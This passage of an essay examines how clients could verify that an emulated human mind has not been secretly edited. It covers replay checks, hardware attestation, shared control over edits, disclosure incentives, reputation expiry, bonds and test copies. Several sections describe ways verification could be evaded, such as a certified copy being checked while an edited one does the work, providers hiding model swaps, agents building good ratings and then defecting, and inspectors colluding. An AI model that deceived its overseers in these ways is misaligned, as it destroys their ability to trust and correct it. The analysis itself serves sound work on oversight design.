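If an emulation is conscious, its replay presumably is too. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program produce "twice as much" conscious experience as one, other things being equal. On this view, an inspector who replays 100 five-minute intervals creates more than eight hours of extra experience, and a full replay makes someone live through the accountant's five weeks again, including any pain or grief. Running the replay faster would not reduce the amount of experience, since they also think that doing the same computation in half the time produces just as much.

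An inspector can't tell the replayed accountant what is happening, because that would be a new input and would change the result. She has to believe it is an ordinary Monday morning. She could have agreed to this in advance, as part of her promise to clients, but Bostrom and Shulman warn that even informed consent does not reliably protect digital minds, especially if somebody has engineered the consent.

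Replaying an ordinary day seems less troubling than hourly resets, because the original accountant already has every memory that the copy loses when the replay ends. The moral concern is therefore mostly whether the repeated experience is bad. An inspector could skip intervals that the accountant had marked as painful, but an editor would then know where to hide an edit.

### Whether the checked mind is the one at work

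A perfect replay shows that an unedited life leads from one snapshot to another, but not that the mind that lived it is the one handling the payroll. An operator could keep a certified accountant running on one machine and let an edited copy serve her clients from another. Nguyen and colleagues point out a similar gap in their protocol, where a trainer could let the verifier check segments from one training run and then submit a model from another. They propose to close it by requiring every segment to begin where the previous one ended, and the last to end at the submitted model.

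A hash can show whether a finished model has been changed, but an emulated accountant is still running while her clients talk to her. Her clients would need her machine to sign every message with a key that works only while the attested software and state are running. An edited copy on another machine could then imitate her perfectly but could not authorise a payment.

This depends on attestation, which is probably the weakest part of the scheme. A chip's signature is only as trustworthy as its maker and the secrecy of its key, and Shavit notes that someone with physical access to the hardware can undermine it. Research in 2025 further weakened confidence in hardware attestation. The accountant's operator has physical access, so clients might want the accountant to run on hardware in somebody else's building.

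Another approach is to look for the second machine. Shavit proposes a directory of the most powerful AI chips, so that a developer could not secretly collect the thousands needed for a large training run. The directory would be less useful if a single hidden copy of the accountant could do the damage, unless emulations also turn out to need a lot of rare hardware.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers how to stop hidden work on machines that inspectors already know about. It suggests making the machines prove how they use more than 95 percent of their computing capacity, for instance by carrying out set tasks. The operator could then use at most 5 percent in secret. That might prevent the secret training of a large model, but a data centre with room for 1,000 emulations could still run 50 in secret.

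Signed messages protect the clients who insist on them. A hidden copy could still borrow money or make promises in the accountant's name to people who didn't check for a signature, and those people might blame her.

### Sharing control over edits

Since spot checks are so likely to miss a single edit, preventing one may be better. The operator could store the accountant on hardware that accepts an outside write only if several people sign it. Suppose five people each hold a key and a write needs three signatures. If an attacker has an independent 10 percent chance of corrupting each keyholder, he has about a 0.9 percent chance of corrupting at least three, compared with 10 percent if one person held the only key. The advantage disappears if the keyholders are copies of one another and have the same weaknesses.

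Bostrom and Shulman recommend that several parties jointly control autonomous military and security forces, to guard against a coup. The accountant's clients face a smaller danger, but the same reasoning applies. Qin and colleagues require the operator's signature before a robot gains authority, because even an operator who has watched months of good behaviour can't rule out changes he didn't see. They conclude that such assurance must be provided by "architecture rather than by track record". For an emulation, though, the operator may be the person clients fear, so his signature alone should not be enough.

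The keyholders also need a way to decide which edits to sign. They could ask an earlier version of the accountant, as Bostrom and Shulman suggest. The operator would apply the edit to a copy of her and let the copy work for a while. He would then restart the accountant's old snapshot, whose hash proves it is the right one, and let her question the copy and read its log. If she objected, the keyholders would refuse to sign.

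The result depends on which snapshot reviews the edit. A snapshot of the accountant from last month might approve one small edit after another, like Gandhi with the pills. Her original self would stop that, but might also veto a harmless improvement because she knew nothing about current tax law or clients. Requiring both to agree would prevent gradual drift, but would also block some good edits.

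The operator must also accept the snapshot's first answer. Otherwise he could restart her until she said yes, which would give him the same advantage as trying one seed after another. A snapshot also preserves only the character she had when the operator made it. If she was dishonest then, she may veto an edit that would make her honest.

### When the records are in order

Veto rights and shared keys produce records of who approved what. *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a way to check such records for AI agents that keep and revise their memories. The test uses the agent's old state, its proposed new state and the evidence for the change to check whether the change followed the agent's rules, not whether the agent still behaves as it did before.

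It treats the agent's state as seven kinds of record: past events, memories, knowledge, beliefs, relationships, rules and a description of itself. Eight main checks cover questions including who authorised a change, whether it rewrote the record of past events, whether it broke a rule that nobody may alter and whether evidence supports a new belief. The verdict is "valid" if every check passes, "invalid" if the evidence contradicts any of them, and "indeterminate" if necessary evidence is missing but nothing contradicts the change.

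This could help with some of the memory edits that are hardest to detect from inside. If the accountant had the false memory of phoning a finance director, a checker using similar rules would look for an authenticated record of the call. It would class the memory as indeterminate if there were no record, and as invalid if the phone log showed that she was speaking to someone else at the time. The test also rejects an old backup presented as an uninterrupted continuation, such as an accountant who was restored in June to her state from March but is said to have been working throughout.

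He and Yu also prove that no test can distinguish authorised changes from unauthorised ones by examining the new state alone. An authorised person and an unauthorised one could propose the same new state, and a test based only on that state would give the same result for both. Even a perfect scan of the accountant's mind therefore could not establish whether anyone had approved an edit.

He and Yu tried the test on artificial records covering ten kinds of legitimate change, ten kinds of invalid change and four kinds of missing evidence. The test classified all 576 main cases correctly. A simple check of how similar the old and new states looked accepted 60 percent of the invalid changes and rejected 21 percent of the legitimate ones. But a program generated the cases from the same rules that the test applies, so the perfect score mainly shows that the software follows its specification. They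 did not run the test on a working agent or compare it with a rival system that was given the rules.

Even a valid verdict would not guarantee good conduct. The seven records leave out the weights of the language model that produces the agent's behaviour, so an agent could have an authorised rule against theft and still steal. Authentic records can also contain falsehoods. If a swindler lies to the accountant on the phone, the log will correctly show that she heard the lie, and a false belief she forms as a result may still have proper evidence behind it. Where the test relies on outside evaluators, their signatures prove who made a judgment but not that it was right, even if several evaluators agree.

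Emulations are also harder to check because a brain has no labelled place for beliefs or rules, which other agents can store as separate entries in a file. An inspector could apply the test to the accountant's contracts, logs and approvals, but would need replay to find out whether her mind had changed only through experience.

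## Whether a checked commitment makes the record informative again

Suppose an inspector replays every interval in the accountant's log, finds no outside writes, and confirms that the mind he checked is the one her clients deal with. If the last step of the argument about her is right, her record should regain the value it lost because hidden edits were possible.

### What a clean check restores

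The replacement model gives a rough estimate of that loss. Suppose a client sees one act a year and half the pool is trustworthy. Suppose also that ordinary experience has a 4 percent chance each year of redrawing the accountant's disposition, which is the upper estimate for humans. After a very long perfect record, the client is 96 percent sure that she is trustworthy. If hidden edits add a separate 10 percent chance of a redraw each year, the same record makes him only 87 percent sure. If a check then finds no hidden edits, he is 96 percent sure again.

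The check is more useful against the well-timed edit described earlier, which kept a client's confidence at 80 percent no matter how long the record was. A check that covers the night before the transaction removes all the doubt that such an edit creates.

The remaining doubt is the kind people have about each other. If the accountant has never had access to more than 50 units at a time, her record contains no evidence about how she behaves with 5,000, and proof that she is still the same person doesn't add any. Emulations would also face situations in which no human has a record, such as auditing one's own copy.

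A check does not make conduct easier to interpret if that conduct depended on being watched. Suppose monthly audits led everyone in the pool to keep honest books for twenty years. The trustworthy accountants and the opportunists then have identical records, so a client who started out 50 percent sure that an accountant was trustworthy is still 50 percent sure. Slow change through experience also continues. At 4 percent a year, the chance of at least one redraw in twenty years is 56 percent, and all of those changes would replay correctly.

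A check can even weaken discipline, because clients who know that nobody has edited the accountant are more likely to blame a bad audit on bad luck. Under the assumptions of the earlier audit example, avoiding a query is worth about 0.12 to her in reputation while hidden edits are possible, but only about 0.05 after a clean check. Clients who accept the inspector's certificate should therefore keep the audits strict.

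### Proof and promise

A clean check proves something about the past, but the client is about to hand over next month's payroll, so he also needs either another check next month or a promise he can rely on.

The economist Thomas Schelling points out in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956, later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, 1960) that true claims are easier to prove than false ones. A healthy man can call in a doctor to confirm it, and a man with a modest income can show his audited books. An emulated accountant who has not been edited can likewise show her log, but it covers only the past, so it can't prove that she will remain unedited next month.

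Schelling's solution is to change one's own incentives so that the claim becomes true. A buyer wants the seller of a house to believe that he won't pay more than $16,000, although the house is worth $20,000 to him. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total, so he won't pay it. The accountant could similarly leave a deposit that she loses if an inspector ever finds an undeclared edit.

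The seller can escape the bet by finding the third party and paying him to cancel it. Schelling suggests betting with many people, so that bringing them all into the negotiation costs too much. If the accountant makes the same promise to fifty clients, a rival who wants her edited has to buy a release from each of them.

A promise also needs somebody to receive it. In a later lecture, *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) notes that courts enforce promises to other people but not vows to oneself. The recipient of a promise can release the person who made it, so someone who has promised only herself can let herself off at any time. The accountant's private resolution never to edit herself would have no legal force, but the same words in a client's contract could, provided she had the legal standing to make one. In the earlier essay, Schelling observes that textbooks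 count being sued among a corporation's privileges, because nobody would lend to a company that no one could take to court. An emulation that the law treated as her host's property would lack this privilege and could not bind herself to anyone.

The promise has to concern something others can observe. A replay can show whether anyone wrote to the accountant's files, but a court could hardly decide whether she had remained honest. Employers already rely on observable evidence in a similar way. Schelling mentions agreements that treat a specified loss of stock as evidence of theft, because nobody can watch every employee.

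Proof and promise also cover different parts of her history. If her operator began keeping hashes two years ago, a clean check covers only the last two of her twenty years. An edit before then would mean that good conduct credited to her from the first eighteen years was somebody else's, and a promise that starts today can't rule out such an edit. For a client who worries about this, she has a two-year record and eighteen earlier years of doubtful value.

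Repeated proof can replace a promise when the work divides into small pieces. Schelling imagines two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. If they take turns making small contributions, neither risks more than one contribution. A client could hire the accountant by the month and renew only after a clean check, so he would never need her promise about next year. This doesn't work for every job. Someone choosing an executor for his will cannot check her after his death, so he has to rely on her promise and on other people to enforce it.

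### Why silence would look suspicious

Once proof is easy to provide, clients can also learn something about an accountant who doesn't offer it. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed how this inference can force everyone to reveal what they know, a process economists call "unravelling".

Suppose a client is choosing among three accountants. The first has never been edited and is worth 100 units to him. The second was edited for boldness and is worth 40, and the third was edited to remove her concern for clients and is worth 10. Each accountant knows her own history. Clients pay whatever they expect an accountant to be worth. The table shows what each one earns after paying for any proof.

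| Accountant | Nobody can prove anything | Proof is free | Proof costs 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never edited | 50 | 100 | 65 |
| Edited for boldness | 50 | 40 | 25 |
| Edited for indifference | 50 | 10 | 25 |

Without proof, clients pay every accountant the average, 50. If proof is free, the unedited accountant shows her log and earns 100. Clients then know that anyone who stays silent is one of the other two, and they pay 25. The bold accountant can earn 40 by showing her log, so she does. Only the indifferent accountant stays silent, so clients can identify her too.

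If proof costs 35, the process stops after the first step, because only the unedited accountant gains by paying for it. The bold one would be left with 5, less than the 10 she would get if clients thought the worst of her, so she stays silent. Clients can then tell that the two silent accountants have had edits, but not which edits each has had.

An unedited accountant whose host lost her logs in a fire would suffer most. When proof is free, clients who didn't know about the fire would pay her 10, what they would pay someone who no longer cared about them.

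*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a survey of research on how sellers reveal quality, lists the assumptions behind the result. Among other things, disclosure must be free, sellers must know their own quality, and buyers must agree on what counts as better quality and draw the right conclusion when a seller discloses nothing. Several of these assumptions could fail for emulations.

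The accountant may not know whether she has been edited. If somebody erased her memory of an edit, she would volunteer for the check in good faith and learn the result along with her clients. But if she suspected this had happened, she might refuse the check because she was afraid of the result.

Clients may also fail to notice silence. Dranove and Jin mention that restaurants usually didn't display their hygiene reports until regulations made them. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory game in which players with private information revealed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback. A firm that hires accountants every week would probably learn to ask for the log, but someone who hires one once in their life might not.

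Clients may also want different things, and some might prefer the bold accountant to a cautious rival. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) shows that when customers differ in how much they care about each of a product's features, a firm may keep its quality secret, whether high or low, even if disclosure is free. One reason is that clearer information can increase price competition. If publishing their edit histories would make the two accountants compete harder on fees, both might prefer to keep those histories vague.

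Work cited by Dranove and Jin suggests that a seller may also keep quiet about a good result for fear of having to report a worse one later. If an accountant published a clean check every month, stopping would strongly suggest an edit, so she might prefer never to start. A law that forced her to publish everything could reduce the evidence available. Drug companies that must report all their findings may run fewer studies of side effects, and hosts that must hand over all their logs may keep fewer of them.

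### Whether the commitment is still voluntary

In the table, nobody forces the bold accountant to show her log. But she earned 50 before anyone could prove anything, and now she earns 40 if she opens her log and less if she doesn't. The new option has left her with lower earnings and less privacy.

The objection to enforceable vows that Schelling says appeals to him most is that people may be pressured into making them. He describes a Los Angeles judge who offered probation instead of six months in custody to a mother convicted of welfare fraud if she agreed to be sterilized. In Schelling's view, the choice was free only if the judge would have given her the same six months had her childbearing not been an issue. He also mentions lie detector tests, which between half a million and a million Americans were expected to face in 1982. Anyone could refuse, but others took refusal as a sign that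 the person had something to hide.

An employer who asks for proof could pass or fail the same test. He passes if he would hire the accountant without a check but pays her more for a clean one, because that gives her a new option. He fails if he would have hired her before checks existed but now won't consider her without one, because she has lost the option of being hired unchecked.

Lawmakers could protect her by making proof unavailable. A ban on asking for edit histories would work like the secret ballot. Schelling notes that a voter who cannot show how he voted cannot sell his vote, but is also safe from threats over it. The ban would also return every client to the first column, where he pays 50 for an accountant who may be worth 10. A narrower rule might let clients ask only when the job gives access to other people's money, and let them see only whether the inspector found an undeclared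 edit.

### What the promise would cost her

Even a promise she makes freely could turn out badly. Schelling gives the example of a man who arranges to forfeit money if anyone sees him smoking and then learns that he is terminally ill and may as well smoke. It is hard to design a way out for him because he set up the commitment to be inescapable.

The accountant's most likely loss is medical, because some conditions might respond only to a direct edit. If she has a 3 percent chance each year of developing one, she has a 46 percent chance of needing such an edit within twenty years. Her clients would suffer too, since an accountant with untreated depression may be slow and careless.

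The promise could also preserve faults in the software. Suppose engineers find that the emulator's learning rules are slightly wrong and are making her more irritable each year. If the promise covers the emulator as well as her files, she can't have the corrected version, and her character would keep changing even though the promise was meant to prevent that.

Schelling warns that the "wrong self" may act first and use a binding commitment to protect its position. An employer could edit the accountant to favor him over outside clients, then have her promise to stay unmodified. Every later check would show that she had kept the promise. Clients therefore need to ask when the promise began and whether anyone edited her before then.

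The employer would gain power in any case if he could decide when to release her. He could forbid a treatment she needed, or allow it in return for lower pay. Human employees can usually see a doctor without asking the firm's clients, and few would sign away that right.

Schelling suggests some ways to soften a commitment. Governments guard against hasty decisions mainly by imposing delays, such as a second reading of a bill. The accountant could promise thirty days' notice of any edit. Clients could then withdraw their money before the edit took effect, and she would never have to wait more than a month for treatment. An independent doctor could approve emergency repairs sooner.

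She could also promise to pay compensation if she has an edit, instead of promising never to have one. Schelling thinks such arrangements might be less effective than forcing people to keep their promises, but also less threatening to society. The difference matters little to clients if they learn of the edit in time, because they mainly need to know that their old evidence no longer applies.

### Letting old evidence expire

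If clients learn of every edit, they can discount the earlier record after each one. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) proposes this for AI agents that hire one another over a network. An agent can advertise that it summarizes contracts, and its provider can replace the model behind it with a cheaper one without changing the advertisement. Under the proposal, each agent publishes its measured reliability, the evidence for it, the model version and an expiry date. An entry might give a reliability of 0.91 for version 3.2, valid for thirty days. When the provider changes the model, the old evidence expires at once and the agent has to be tested again.

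Mittal shows that honest advertising is the better strategy when the burden of keeping up a false claim is greater than the gain from it. He has not measured this in a working network. His simulation uses invented figures, and he presents it only as an illustration of the mathematics.

The same condition suggests that an emulation's record should not expire completely after every edit, because clients who overreact to honest declarations will get fewer of them. Suppose the accountant declares an edit for boldness, clients then disregard her whole record, and she loses 60 units of business. If a hidden edit has a 10 percent chance of discovery, she will declare it only if the penalty for hiding it is more than 600. If clients instead discount the record in proportion to the risk and she loses only 15, a penalty above 150 is enough.

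Evidence can also expire with time alone. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, built Cairn, a service on which AI agents rate data sources, tools and one another. A rating loses half its weight every three days. The overall score is

cμ + (1 − c)/2, with c = n/(n + 3),

where μ is the average rating after a small adjustment and n is the remaining weight of evidence. With no evidence, the score is 0.5 with zero confidence, and users are meant to treat that as missing information and not as an average performance.

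Suppose the accountant had just received perfect ratings worth 1,000 units of evidence, giving her a score of 0.998. If she then took thirty days off, less than one unit of evidence would remain, and her score would fall to 0.54. Discounting old ratings this quickly might be sensible for an online tool whose owner could change it on any day, but for a mind that changes at a human rate it discards nearly everything clients have learned. The main benefit of a check is that clients can stop discounting the record this way.

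Rapid expiry doesn't protect clients from a single well-timed betrayal either. Chard and colleagues simulated agents that gave correct answers for a while and then only wrong ones. The system identified 95 percent of these agents within the period studied, but only after they had started giving wrong answers.

Their simulations also show how an accountant could be unable to rebuild her record after a declared edit. When agents chose partners at random, the system scored a perfect 1.00 at detecting liars. When they chose only partners that already had good ratings, the score fell to 0.07, because nobody tried the others and so there was no new evidence about them. A newly edited accountant's record can recover only if someone gives her small jobs.

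A track record can expire after an edit only if people learn about the edit. A provider can avoid Mittal's rule by hiding a change of model, and an accountant can avoid it by hiding an edit. A check would make declarations believable.

### Bonds, hosts and clans

Another possibility is to leave the accountant's mind alone and make misconduct expensive by having her post a bond, a sum that clients keep if she steals. The bond works the same way whether her dishonesty came from an edit, from experience or from birth, so nobody has to look at her files.

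The bond may have to be large. Suppose she cares only about money, her future business is worth 500 units to her, and the payroll is worth 1,000. If theft has a 10 percent chance of discovery, she needs 10,000 units at stake to make it unprofitable, so the bond must be 9,500. If half of all thefts are discovered, a bond of 1,500 is enough. An emulation whose wages barely cover her hardware could not afford either bond. A bond also restrains her only while she still cares about losing it.

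Mittal applies the idea to inspectors as well. An inspector could post a bond against his own certificates and lose it to the client if a second inspection showed that one of them was false. Mittal admits that an inspector and the party he certifies could still profit from colluding until clients had seen enough bad results to notice.

The host could pay instead. If a thief breaks into the host's hardware and edits the accountant, a bond would punish her for something she couldn't prevent. Making the host liable puts the cost on the party that controls the hardware's security, and it compensates the client even if nobody catches the thief. But a host that must pay for her thefts will want to control whom she works for, what she reads and whether she can have treatment, so this arrangement could give the host power over her like the employer's.

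Hanson expects clans to be units of finance and liability, because copies of one person would trust each other more than families or identical twins do now. A clan of a thousand could raise the 9,500 units by collecting less than ten from each member. Its members would also know how the accountant normally thinks and might notice a change that a client would miss. Hanson adds that clans might buy shares in the firms that employ their members, which would give them a further reason to keep those members honest.

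Group liability gives the whole clan a reason to discourage risky edits, but it makes innocent copies liable for a theft by someone who may no longer resemble them. A clan might also prefer to hide a member's edit to protect its reputation. Hanson expects favouritism within clans to be a more serious problem than favouritism within families is today.

All of these arrangements reduce how much a client needs to know about the accountant's character, and for ordinary bookkeeping they may take fewer resources than replaying her life.

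### Testing a copy instead

Making the record informative again may be unnecessary. A client who wants to know what a human accountant would do with an unguarded payroll can only look for similar occasions in her past. With an emulation, he could ask for a copy, give it an unguarded payroll and watch what it does, as Shulman expects testers to do. A new emulation might then be more predictable than a human with a spotless record.

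Such tests would address two of the usual limits of a record, because they can cover situations that have never come up and can place the copy where it believes nobody is watching. They are also much faster. A client who watches ordinary dealings may wait years for the one in a thousand in which the indifferent accountant would steal, but a tester who knows what to look for can stage that situation on the first day.

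If the copy can't tell tests from reality, any suspicion of a test that might make her behave well must also be present when the real accountant handles the real payroll. Suppose the accountant cares only about money and would lose her 500 units of future business if she were caught stealing in a test. If the 1,000-unit payroll is real, stealing it is worth 950 on average, after allowing for the 10 percent chance of discovery. She will leave it alone if she thinks there is at least a 66 percent chance that she is in a test. Clients could achieve this by staging about two convincing tests for every real payroll, as long as the copies cared what happened to the original.

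Shulman also recognizes that others could misuse the technique. A ruler could test copies for obedience and staff an entire army, police force and bureaucracy with them, which might make a dictatorship permanent. On a smaller scale, an employer who paid for the tests would probably select accountants for loyalty to himself, so outside clients would learn little from a certificate that an accountant had passed.

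In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to the paper, Hanson doubts that such close control over values would be worthwhile. He thinks detecting differences in values could be expensive, because a large mind's values may not be separable from the rest of it. Making minds more loyal might also make them less flexible. And if operators always return to one tested version, they lose what copies learned in different jobs, since there may be no easy way to merge it. He expects contracts and property rights to achieve most of the same cooperation more cheaply.

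Relying on tests in place of a record has the further problem that test results go out of date in the same way. A test result applies to the mind as it was when tested, and that mind may be edited before the job. Suppose tests make a client 99 percent sure that one accountant won't steal, and a long record makes him 96 percent sure of another. If each has a 5 percent chance of being secretly edited before the job so that she is certain to steal, his confidence in both falls by the same proportion, to about 94 percent for the first and 91 percent for the second.

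Tests can therefore replace a long record, but not the check. Unless the accountant is a frozen snapshot, she would need new tests from time to time, and proof that nobody had edited her since the last tests.

A long record still has an advantage over testing when the question is how an emulated accountant will behave after years of the same work. Testers could run a copy of her through ten years of bookkeeping at a thousand times human speed and have the answer in under four days, but they would still pay for ten years of computing. If wages are at most four times running costs, that computing would cost at least two and a half years of her pay. The copy would also have to live through a decade of staged work. An accountant who has already spent ten years at a real job has produced the same evidence while earning her living.
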